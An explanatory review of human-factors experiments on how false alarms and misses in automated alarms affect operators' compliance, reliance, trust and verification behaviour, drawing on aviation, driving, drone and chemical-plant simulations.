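More time on a task does not always help operators adapt. In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, described by Onnasch and colleagues, people monitored aircraft displays for three sessions of about 100 minutes, with automation that was 87, 98 or 99.7 per cent reliable. People with the more reliable systems detected fewer of the failures that the automation missed and took longer to respond to them, and their performance did not improve with time.

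How operators adapt also depends on whether they find out about the failures they miss. The drone pilots learned of every failure they had overlooked from a flashing screen and a loud alarm, but the students never learned of theirs. At work, a missed failure may have severe consequences that are slow to appear, as when an engine overheats for some time before it breaks down.

Even when people notice an error, they may watch more closely only for a short time. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch videos. In one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended, although their trust took longer to recover. The researchers had expected the extra monitoring to fade slowly. A swerve is easy to notice,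 so looking up during one is more like answering an alarm than checking without one, and the more relevant result here is how quickly drivers returned to their old habits afterwards.

Repeated reminders may keep people watching for longer. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people use a simulated car for five drives, with a day or two between them. In one of their two studies, the car sometimes reached a limit, asked the driver to take over and switched itself off a few seconds later. These events helped sustain monitoring over the five drives. The car also warned anyone who looked away from the road for too long, so the experimenters were measuring both prompted and unprompted checks. Nkusi and colleagues note that few studies so far have tested each person over several sessions.

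Trained staff may also behave differently from students, but there is little evidence on this. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, on a version of the same task battery. The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent reliable. However, the study measured "reliance" as the time they left the automation switched on, not how closely they watched it. Each trial lasted only five minutes, which gave even experienced aviators little chance to tell a 70 per cent system from a 90 per cent one.

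## Do false alarms also change what operators do in silence?

Designers who set a low alarm threshold accept that operators may hesitate when the alarm sounds, because the alarm will miss so few failures that operators can ignore the gauges while it is silent and do other work. Operators get this benefit only if false alarms don't also make them doubt that silence means all is well. The drone pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with a perfect alert, but their alert also missed a failure, so they had some reason to look.

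### Three possible patterns

There are three main hypotheses about how false alarms and misses affect the two behaviours.

| Hypothesis | False alarms weaken | Misses weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Compliance | Reliance |
| One general trust | Compliance and reliance | Compliance and reliance |
| Lopsided effects | Compliance and reliance | Reliance |

A rational operator who knew the alarm's predictive values would respond to alarms and check during silence independently. If operators have one general level of trust, any alarm error lowers it, making them slower to answer the alarm and more likely to check when it is silent. The lopsided pattern comes from experiments rather than a theory, so it still needs an explanation.

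Some early evidence for independence came from *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, in which Dixon and Wickens (2006) concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent of each other". In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the concurrent tasks.

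Dixon and colleagues' description of the same results sounds more lopsided. They say that misses affected only reliance, but false alarms appeared to affect both behaviours. The measures of concurrent performance were too insensitive to provide strong statistical evidence. They also cite an experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Johnson in which false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did.

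### Thirty-two errors of one kind

To get a clearer answer, Dixon and colleagues gave participants a more sensitive concurrent task and many more alarm errors. Thirty-two students, eight in each of four groups, did the joystick task while monitoring the hard-to-read gauge. They completed 20 practice trials and 80 scored trials of 30 seconds each. The gauge went out of range in half of the scored trials. The alarm was a synthesised voice saying "one".

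The experimenters told students who had an alarm whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's response was correct. Dixon and colleagues excluded one student in the miss-prone group for unusually poor steering.

| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
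| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Steering error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Response time after a true alarm | 0.91 s (no alarm, matching trials) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

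The original text gives a steering error of 98 for the group without an alarm and 131 for the group with a perfect one. These figures appear to be swapped, because a lower error is better and the text also describes the perfect alarm as improving performance. The table shows them the other way round. The difference between these groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Misses did not seem to weaken compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm. They were probably watching the gauge more, which could have helped them respond quickly, but students without an alarm had to watch it too and took 0.91 seconds. This evidence is weakened by the small number of alarms, since each student heard only eight from the miss-prone system.

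The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so students had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet before any alarm or failure, they steered much worse than students with a perfect alarm. The same difference appeared in trials with neither a failure nor an alarm, although each student in the false-alarm group had only eight such trials. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had weakened reliance as well as compliance.

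This is the best-known evidence for the lopsided pattern, but weak reliance alone doesn't explain it. A student who stopped trusting the alarm's silence altogether should steer about as well as someone with no alarm, but the false-alarm group steered worse. Something else must have been taking up their attention, unless the difference between these small groups was partly due to chance.

The students may have been preparing for the next alarm. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and it was right only 56 per cent of the time. The gauge's safe range changed with every trial, so it would have made sense to work out the range early, to be ready to judge the alarm that was almost certainly coming.

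Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought the group's slow responses counted against it, since preparation should make decisions quicker. Slow responses don't rule it out, because these students might have been even slower without preparing. If they were preparing, the extra looks were not a sign that they doubted the silence. An operator whose alarm sounds once a day would have little reason to prepare in this way.

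The agreement rates also don't show that false alarms weakened reliance. Students agreed with 92 per cent of correct silences from the false-alarm-prone system and 93 per cent from the perfect one. This is weak evidence that reliance was intact, because the first figure is based on eight trials per student and a student can agree with a silence after checking it. But because the rates barely differ, the case for the lopsided pattern in this experiment depends on the steering results.

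Dixon and colleagues also concluded that false alarms were more harmful overall than misses. The evidence is fairly strong for failure detection, where students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than both those with the miss-prone system and those with no alarm. But the difference in steering between the two imperfect systems was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms harmed the concurrent task more than misses did.

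### Could one level of trust produce a lopsided pattern?

Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that separate processes are not the only possible explanation when false alarms affect both checking during silence and responding to alarms, while misses affect only checking. Suppose people's trust in a perfect alarm is 10 out of 10, misses lower it to 7, and false alarms lower it to 4. If people start checking during silence when trust falls below 8, and start hesitating after alarms when it falls below 5, then misses will change only their checking and false alarms will change both behaviours, even though both kinds of error act through trust alone.

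In this example, misses weaken reliance but not compliance, while false alarms weaken both. A single level of trust produces this difference because false alarms here lower trust more than misses do, and reliance requires more trust than compliance does.

If false alarms harmed compliance more than misses did, but misses harmed reliance more, a single level of trust could not easily explain both results. The error that lowered trust more should harm both behaviours more.

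In Stephen Rice's *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation* (2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that indicated whether it had detected one. The aid's reliability ranged from 55 to 100 per cent. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and also slightly reduced reliance. Misses greatly reduced reliance, with a slight drop in compliance.

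Rice concluded that each type of error mainly affected one behaviour but also affected the other to a lesser extent. None of the three hypotheses fully fits this result. It suggests that operators distinguish between an alarm's sound and its silence, but that any error also somewhat lowers their opinion of the whole system.

Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, used a similar task in which participants looked for an enemy target after receiving the aid's recommendation. They compared four models and found that only a model with multiple processes explained the results. This is evidence against a single level of trust, but not against crossover effects, because separate processes can still influence each other.

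Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, again found that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. The experimental results therefore conflict on whether misses affect compliance. Rice's 2009 result suggests that any such effect is small, so an experiment could easily fail to detect it.

### When neither indication is perfect

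In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, each imperfect alarm system made only one kind of error. Silence from the false-alarm-prone system was always correct, and alarms from the miss-prone system were always correct. Real alarm systems usually make both kinds of error, and the contrast between a perfectly reliable signal and a poor one might have made participants respond unusually.

Wiczorek and colleagues therefore used aids that could both raise false alarms and miss targets. Sixty students did the blurred-digit task, 15 in each of four groups. In two groups, the aid had an NPV of 0.90 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. In the other two, it had a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. Half of the images contained the target.

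For the two groups with the same NPV, a green "no target" cue was right nine times out of ten, so by Meyer's reasoning the students in both groups should have relied on it equally. Those with a PPV of 0.95 clearly relied on it, but for those with a PPV of 0.75, reliance as measured by the cutoff was indistinguishable from zero. False alarms had apparently stopped the second group from using an equally accurate cue.

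They had a lot to gain from using it. Students gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 10 for each error, whether a miss or a false alarm. With these payoffs, the best cutoff is the natural logarithm of the odds against a target, divided by the person's sensitivity. After a green cue, the odds against a target were nine to one, and students with the less accurate aids had an unaided sensitivity of about 1.4. They should therefore have raised their cutoff by about ln 9 / 1.4, or 1.6, from the ideal unaided cutoff of zero.

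Response times showed a weaker version of the same effect. A green cue sped up students' correct answers by 0.94 seconds when the PPV was 0.95 and by 0.42 seconds when it was 0.75. The smaller gain is still more than two standard errors above zero. By this measure, the false alarms reduced reliance by about half.

Changing the NPV had no significant effect on compliance. This seems to complete the lopsided pattern, but the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small influence of misses on compliance, such as the one Rice reported. With 15 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation, which is very large, but only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect half that size.

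Wiczorek and colleagues analysed the effect of PPV on reliance and the effect of NPV on compliance separately, and didn't test whether the two effects differed in size. Finding that one is significant and the other is not doesn't establish that they differ. The experiment gives good evidence that false alarms can weaken reliance, but much weaker evidence that misses leave compliance unchanged.

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a "sluggish" strategy in which people move their cutoff in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough. This could explain why students in all four groups underused good cues and did worse than the cues alone, but not why students with the lower PPV made so much less use of a green cue that was equally accurate.

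### Are false alarms simply more noticeable?

A false alarm interrupts operators, who soon discover that nothing is wrong, but they may never find out about a miss. False alarms might therefore reduce their trust in an alarm more than misses do, even when false alarms are no more common. Dixon and colleagues suggested that annoyance could add to this loss of trust, until operators think of the alarm as generally unreliable and stop distinguishing false alarms from misses.

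Rice and McCarley found some support for this explanation. The lopsided effect shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. If operators were reacting only to how often each indication was wrong, the form of the message should not have mattered.

Wiczorek and colleagues made the warning and the all-clear about equally noticeable, with a coloured rectangle for each, and told students after every trial whether their answer was correct. False alarms still weakened reliance, so a difference in what appeared on the screen cannot fully explain the effect. People might still pay more attention to a warning than to an equally visible all-clear, but the experiment did not measure this.

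A later experiment casts doubt on whether false alarms are generally worse than misses when the two errors look alike. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* reports an attempt to replicate an earlier finding that people used false-alarm-prone aids less than miss-prone ones, even when the two errors looked alike. Participants screened simulated baggage, either alone or with an aid. They reported targets that were present faster when they had the miss-prone aid, but response times and accuracy showed no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses.

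### Do frequent sounds distract people?

A false-alarm-prone system also sounds more often, and the resulting disruption could be mistaken for weak reliance. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students heard the voice 72 times in the scored trials with this system, 40 times with the perfect alarm, and eight times with the miss-prone one.

But the steering measurement in each trial stopped when the voice spoke, so the sound could not have disrupted the measured steering directly. It could have affected steering only through an after-effect from earlier trials or through anticipation of the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggested giving every group the same number of attention-grabbing events, which would separate the effect of the sounds from the effect of the errors.

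A bigger problem is that most measures of performance on the concurrent task cover periods with alarms as well as silence. Lowering the alarm threshold gives operators less reason to check during silence but interrupts them more often, so performance could get better or worse depending on which effect is larger.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found a case in which it got better. Student pilots did a joystick task while monitoring a display of nearby aircraft, and an alert warned them of possible conflicts. In a sequence of 80 aircraft, an on-off alert gave one group of 12 pilots 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts. For another group of 12, it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

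The pilots who had more false alarms and fewer misses steered better, with an average error of 244.7 compared with 273.7. They also identified conflicts much more accurately, for reasons that Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. So a lower alarm threshold doesn't have to harm concurrent work. False alarms may still have changed how much the pilots relied on the system, because the reduction in misses could have outweighed any harm from the false alarms.

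Spoken alerts may also have distracted pilots. The improvement in steering was smaller with them than with visual alerts. In the group with more false alarms, steering was slightly worse with spoken alerts than with visual ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the other group, the type of alert made no difference. The number of sounds may therefore matter, but in this experiment its effect did not cancel the benefit of fewer misses.

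Colcombe's dissertation reports the opposite result for concurrent tasks. Aids with higher false-alarm rates increased steering error and made working memory less accurate, and spoken alerts again tended to draw attention away from the concurrent task. Because similar experiments give such inconsistent results, it is risky to infer reliance from concurrent performance alone, particularly when alarms are frequent.

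### Are people more afraid of missing something?

Another explanation is that people might need more confidence in a system to leave the gauges unchecked than to act on a warning, because a miss is usually more dangerous than a false alarm. Any loss of trust, whether from false alarms or misses, would then affect their reliance on the system's silence before it affected their responses to warnings.

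This would explain the two thresholds in the invented example above, and how a lopsided pattern could arise even if false alarms were no more noticeable than misses. But in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students lost the same number of points for either error, so they would have had to come to the experiment already fearing omissions.

In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) tested the idea by changing how serious the task seemed. Seventy-two students looked for the digit 3 in an image that appeared for one second, together with a cue from an aid. They could answer immediately or give up two points to see the image for another three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten.

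Half of the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Within each half, one aid was prone to false alarms (PPV 0.6, NPV 0.8), one was prone to misses (PPV 0.8, NPV 0.6), and one was neutral (both 0.8).

In the cancer task, students with the false-alarm-prone aid often looked again after both kinds of cue, although its "no target" cues were as accurate as the neutral aid's. In the tissue task they looked again much less, and the extra checking disappeared. The apparent stakes made little difference to students with the other two aids. Wiczorek and Meyer took this as a sign that perceived risk influences whether false alarms also make people doubt an aid when it gives no alarm.

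The neutral aid's two cues were equally accurate, but students who used it rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. Wiczorek and Meyer saw this as evidence that people are particularly reluctant to miss something. They did not regard it as decisive, and the same difference appeared in the tissue task, where neither answer was supposed to be more dangerous.

A simpler explanation is that it's harder to confirm that a target is absent than that it's present. A person can confirm that an image contains a 3 by finding one digit, but has to rule out all nine to confirm that it doesn't, which is difficult in one second. Students would then recheck "no target" cues more often even if they had no special fear of omissions. A similar problem can arise with real gauges, because one abnormal reading can confirm a fault, while ruling one out may mean checking several instruments.

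This experiment also does not establish the lopsided pattern statistically, although it appears in the averages. The 72 students were split among six combinations of aid and risk, with about 12 in each. They rechecked more in the cancer task overall, and the effect of risk depended on the aid, but the interaction between type of aid and type of cue was not significant. A significant interaction would have been the most direct evidence that false alarms and misses affected checking differently after alarms and during silence.

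### Does trust carry the effect?

If false alarms weaken reliance by damaging a general sense of trust, people's trust ratings should help explain what they do in silence. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* with 88 participants, far more than in the experiments by Dixon and colleagues or Wiczorek and colleagues. Participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a secondary signalling system. Everyone used both a 90 per cent reliable version and a 60 per cent reliable one. The errors were mostly false alarms in half of the design and mostly misses in the other half. Participants were also divided into a high-risk and a low-risk group.

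The overall results matched independence, with false alarms affecting only compliance and misses affecting only reliance. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues also fits poorly with the lopsided pattern, because reliance fell by about a quarter when the NPV dropped from 0.98 to 0.93, even though alarms were more often true at the lower NPV.

Chancey and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which examines whether one variable affects another through a third. They found that false alarms lowered trust and that lower trust was in turn associated with weaker compliance. People also relied less on a system that missed failures, but the evidence suggested that this was not because their ratings of trust had fallen.

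This undermines the idea that compliance and reliance reflect two separate kinds of trust, one in alarms and one in silence. Trust seemed to matter for the effects of false alarms but not for those of misses. An operator who learns that a system misses failures may start watching the gauges too, much as people look more often at any display where something new is likely to appear. This wouldn't require a change in how the operator feels about the alarm.

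Participants had rated three grounds for trusting the system: its performance, the process by which it worked, and its purpose. The results were more complicated in the high-risk group, where beliefs about purpose linked false alarms to compliance and beliefs about process linked them to reliance. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which also describes an experiment with 88 participants, adds that false alarms influenced beliefs about performance first and, through them, the other two grounds for trust. It found no such path from misses to reliance.

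False alarms can be linked to reliance through trust even though they had no clear effect on reliance overall, because the indirect effect may be too small to show up in the total or another effect may offset it. Mediation analysis can't prove that trust caused the behaviour, because the researchers measured trust but did not control it. Someone who has already decided to watch a system closely may rate it as less trustworthy because of that decision.

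Operators who doubt how an alarm works might reasonably doubt its silence too. An operator who doesn't know the NPV has to judge it partly from the alarm's other behaviour. Frequent false alarms may mean that designers set a low threshold, which would make silence more trustworthy, or that the sensor is poor, which would make it less so. The operator can't tell which is true from the false alarms alone.

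In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, the aid with the lower PPV was a poorer detector overall, although its "no target" cues were as accurate as the other aid's. Students who judged the aid as a whole would have been reasonable to rate it lower, but mistaken to apply that judgment to its "no target" cues. This explanation is less convincing for Dixon and colleagues' students, who knew in advance which way their alarm would err and had 80 scored trials in which it never missed a failure.

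People may also extend an opinion from one aid to another, as Foroughi and colleagues concluded from their experiment with three displays. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* combines this idea with Meyer's distinction. If operators can lose trust in one instrument because of another's errors, they might sometimes lose trust in an alarm's silence because of its false warnings.

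Risk may help explain why the experiments disagree. In both Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment and Chancey and colleagues', false alarms showed signs of affecting behaviour in silence only when participants thought more was at stake. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from subgroups and from laboratory versions of risk. If the effect is real, a designer who tests an alarm on volunteers with nothing at stake could underestimate how much its false alarms will make operators check when it is silent.

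## What happens when an alarm can be verified before acting?

An operator with access to the raw data can check whether an alarm is true instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. But checking interrupts the concurrent task, so the operator has to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption.

Manzey and colleagues studied this decision in four experiments with 256 students in all. Students could not check alarms in the first experiment but could in the second. The other two tested what happens when checking takes longer and when people have more to do.

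### A chemical plant with no way to check

In the first experiment, 56 students each ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. Containers of the finished product passed through a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light for a good container and a red light for a faulty one. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. At the same time, students used mental arithmetic to work out how much of a chemical the plant was short of, then ordered that amount. Each correct order earned 1.5 points. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the mistake was a miss or a false alarm.

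In every group, the alarm had a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. The groups' PPVs differed only because the share of faulty containers ranged from 5 to 81 per cent. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the experimenters then gave them the true numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so they didn't have to guess how reliable the alarm was.

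The table shows how many students followed each strategy in the second of two blocks of 100 containers.

| PPV | Ignored 90% or more of alarms | Mixed | Obeyed 90% or more of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students in the three groups with a PPV of up to 0.5, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, three obeyed nearly every one and 16 had a mixed strategy. Each group's average response rate was close to its PPV, which made it look as if everyone were matching probabilities. But even the students with a mixed strategy tended to respond more often than matching would predict. At a PPV of 0.5, for example, they obeyed 66 per cent of alarms.

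The psychologist James Bliss had described both strategies earlier. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, alarms were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and most participants responded at roughly the same rates. Only about 10 per cent went to extremes, responding to every alarm at 75 per cent or to none at 25 per cent. When Bliss reviewed a set of his own studies in 2003, he found that at most 12 per cent of participants responded in this extreme way when they could verify alarms, compared with up to 52 per cent when they could not. According to Manzey and colleagues, those studies covered only alarms that were true 50 to 75 per cent of the time, while at work most alarms are usually false.

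Because both errors carried equal penalties, the best policy in the plant was to obey every alarm when the PPV was above 0.5 and ignore every alarm when it was below. Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic, and students with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent more orders than the others. Manzey and colleagues suspect that students who used a mixed strategy were reluctant to ignore every alarm and settled on a compromise.

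Students could not verify a green light either. In the three groups with the highest NPVs (0.86 to 0.98), everyone let nearly all the green-light containers pass. In the group with the lowest NPV, 0.41, reworking all of these containers would have been right 59 per cent of the time, but only two of the ten students did so. People seem to find it harder to act when an unreliable system gives no alarm than to ignore the alarms it does give.

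### Did students ignore alarms because they mistrusted them?

Wiczorek and Manzey tested this explanation in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, with what appear to be the same 56 students. After practice, the students estimated the numbers of true and false alarms, and before the second block they rated their trust in the alarms. Their estimates of the PPV correlated at 0.65 with the share of alarms they obeyed, and trust did not account for this link.

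Students trusted the alarm least at a PPV of 0.5 and somewhat more at 0.1, where they ignored the most alarms. They may have been rating how predictable the alarm was, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to deal with. A single rating is a crude measure of trust, but the result suggests that many of these students ignored alarms because they had correctly judged that responding was not worth their time.

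### Adding an eight-second check

In the second experiment, 80 students could check any container, whether its light was red or green. They opened a menu, chose the container and waited two seconds for a heat image that always showed its true condition. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could verify alarms before acting. In the two groups with the lowest PPVs, nobody ignored 90 per cent of alarms, and only two of the 32 students ignored more than half in the second block. Students most often cross-checked alarms at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.9, they most often obeyed without checking, but 11 of the 16 still checked a substantial share of alarms.

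The students whose alarms were most often false made the best decisions about them. They were right after 98 per cent of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, compared with 82 per cent at 0.7, where more students skipped the check. To gain this accuracy, students did less of the concurrent task. The three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less averaged 60.5 orders per block, while students in the first experiment had averaged 74.7.

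The points system can be used to estimate whether the checks were worthwhile. Without a check, a student does best by choosing the more likely answer, which is wrong as often as the smaller of PPV and 1 − PPV. A check turns each of these errors into a correct decision, a gain of four points, so checking after an alarm is worth on average four times the smaller probability. The same calculation applies to silence, with NPV in place of PPV.

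| PPV | Value of checking an alarm | NPV | Value of checking a silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 points | 0.98 | 0.1 points |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 1.6 |

At the rate students were completing orders, eight seconds of work was worth about one point. By this estimate, they should have ignored alarms at a PPV of 0.1, checked them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and obeyed them at 0.9. But students checked less only at the high end of the PPV range, and Manzey and colleagues called the continued checking at low PPVs "over-checking". It lost students only about half a point per alarm, so they may not have noticed.

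An alarm is as likely to be false at a PPV of 0.1 as it is to be true at a PPV of 0.9. Yet students accepted a 10 per cent risk of reworking a good container but checked alarms to avoid a 10 per cent risk of passing a bad one, although each mistake lost them two points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse. They also suggest that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for an error made by following an aid than for one made by ignoring it. Sending a container for rework also took only a couple of clicks, which may have made students more willing to obey alarms than they would be in a real plant.

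Students also checked about 40 per cent of green lights when the NPV was 0.93, but almost none when it was 0.98. The same difference in NPV had no visible effect in the first experiment, probably because students who doubted a green light could only rework a container that was very likely fine. Most checks of green lights were not worthwhile either, by the estimate in the table.

Students with the highest share of false alarms checked green lights the least, so Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms weaken reliance. Their design was not a strong test of that idea, because green lights were also correct most often in the groups with the most false alarms.

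### Slower checks and busier operators

In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 60 students inspect two readings per check instead of one, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. Students checked somewhat less than in the second experiment, and the reduction was larger for green lights than for alarms. Cross-checking was still the most common response to alarms at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7, and only three students ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms.

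Giving people more work had a much clearer effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant in the plant's tanks by opening and closing valves in a set order. At a PPV of 0.1, they now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. At 0.7, they obeyed most alarms without checking. Checks remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. Students also relied more on the green lights. At an NPV of 0.93, they checked about 9 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent in the second experiment.

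The extra task mattered much more than the slower check, and it isn't clear why. At the rate students earned points from their other work, they gave up about 1.6 points to make a 14-second check. If a check in the fourth experiment again took eight seconds, they gave up about 1.7 points, or less if the coolant exchange kept running in the meantime. The two changes therefore increased the points lost to checking by similar amounts. People may respond more to how busy they feel than to how long a check takes, but the experiments did not test this.

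### How people settle into a strategy

Students in the plant study knew their alarm's accuracy before the test began. Schuler and Yang didn't tell participants how accurate their aid was, so that they could observe how people's strategies changed with experience. Their 41 students each did 100 ten-second trials of the joystick and photograph tasks, seeing one display at a time. The aid signaled danger in 30 trials and was right in 21 of them (a PPV of 0.70). It signaled safety in the other 70 and was right in 59 (an NPV of 0.84). After each trial, students learned how they had done.

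| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blind compliance | 29% | 54% |
| Students above 90% | 4 | 16 |
| Students below 10% | 19 | 15 |
| Mean blind reliance | 44% | 65% |
| Students above 90% | 8 | 20 |
| Students below 10% | 9 | 6 |

Few students gradually learned to match probabilities, although the movement of both means towards the aid's accuracy could suggest that they did. By the last quarter, most were at one extreme or the other, and the standard deviation of blind compliance was 46 percentage points, close to the 50 it would have been if every student had scored either zero or 100.

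Each quarter contained only seven or eight alarms on average, so a student had to treat all of them alike to count as extreme. Some people with a mixed strategy would do this by chance, but chance could hardly explain 31 of 41 doing so.

Checking less helped students with the joystick task. The share of time they spent on the joystick display rose from 89 to 94 per cent, and their mean joystick score rose from 156 to 202 out of 250, partly because of practice. Their scores for detecting threats barely changed, so trusting the aid more often did little harm to detection.

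Schuler ran a larger experiment with the same two tasks and counted checked and ignored alarms separately. It involved 125 students and five aids with PPVs from 0.18 to 0.67. At the highest PPV, students dismissed about 2 per cent of alarms without checking them. At the lowest, they dismissed 8 per cent in the first quarter and 36 per cent in the last, when six of the 25 students ignored nearly every alarm.

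The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared even though everyone could verify alarms, probably because checking took points away from the joystick task. Schuler estimated that each check lost participants about four points there, while a correct decision about a threat earned at most five. Even at a PPV of 0.5, a check could save only 2.5 points on average. By these figures, nobody should have checked, and the best policy was again to respond to every alarm when the PPV was above 0.5 and to none when it was below.

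Most groups moved in that direction, but slowly. At the lowest PPV, students were still checking 59 per cent of alarms in the last quarter. Schuler's estimate of how much checking hurt joystick performance is also rough, because it compares average scores on trials with and without a check. Students checked more in the early trials, when they were less practised, and those who checked often may have been worse at the joystick task anyway.

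In Schuler's meta-analysis, people became more likely to follow an alarm blindly than to check it once its PPV reached about 0.7. When there was no alarm, they became more likely to trust the silence than to check once the NPV reached about 0.6. The figures for checking come from only two or three articles, and such crossover points probably depend on how much time or effort a check takes.

### Is it a mistake to ignore alarms?

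The plant experiments suggest that false alarms alone are not enough to cause the cry-wolf effect, although many explanations of it start from operators losing trust after too many false alarms. At a PPV of 0.1, nine in ten alarms were false in all four experiments. Most students ignored these alarms when they could not check them, but hardly any did when they could check and had only one other task. Ignoring alarms became common again when students were busier. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so other differences may have played a part, but the students came from similar groups and did nearly the same job.

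This makes ignoring alarms look less like carelessness and more like a reasonable response to having no practical way to check them. If so, telling operators to take alarms seriously may help less than giving them raw data they can read quickly and enough time to read it. Manzey and colleagues similarly conclude that easy checks and a moderate workload can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect.

Behavior that was reasonable in the experiment could be dangerous in a real plant, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. For high-risk settings where operators cannot verify alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm. Where the positive predictive value can be above 0.5, they suggest automating the response, since people would obey nearly every alarm anyway.

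The check in these experiments was also perfectly accurate, but a real gauge may leave the operator in doubt. It isn't known how informative a check has to be before people stop ignoring alarms.

### Telling operators how accurate the alarm is

When checking takes too much time or effort, operators must rely on what they know about the alarm's accuracy. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of describing that accuracy. They analysed data from 60 students who did the joystick and photograph tasks with two aids, one right 74 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. Some students knew only this overall accuracy, some knew the PPV and NPV, and the rest knew the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate (the share of threat-free trials in which the aid stays silent).

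The table gives the shares of silences and alarms that students followed without checking.

| What students knew | Reliance, 74% aid | Reliance, 90% aid | Compliance, 74% aid | Compliance, 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 32% | 58% |
| PPV and NPV | 84% | 91% | 18% | 48% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 33% | 55% |

The poorer aid had a PPV of 0.54 and an NPV of 0.92, so the 74 per cent figure overstated the reliability of its alarms and understated the reliability of its silence. Students who knew the predictive values relied on its silence far more than the other students did. The differences in compliance were not statistically significant.

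Students who knew only the hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total scores. To base a decision on these rates, they would have needed the base rate, which they were not given, and a calculation with Bayes's theorem that most people find difficult. Students who knew a single figure, the overall accuracy, scored nearly as well as those who knew the predictive values.

Du and colleagues treated the NPV as the ideal rate of reliance, which is probability matching. By their standard, a student whose aid had an NPV of 0.92 should have relied on 92 per cent of its silences. But checking a silence from this aid could save at most 0.4 points on average, probably less than the student lost by checking, so relying on every silence would have been better. Students who knew the predictive values came closest to both standards.

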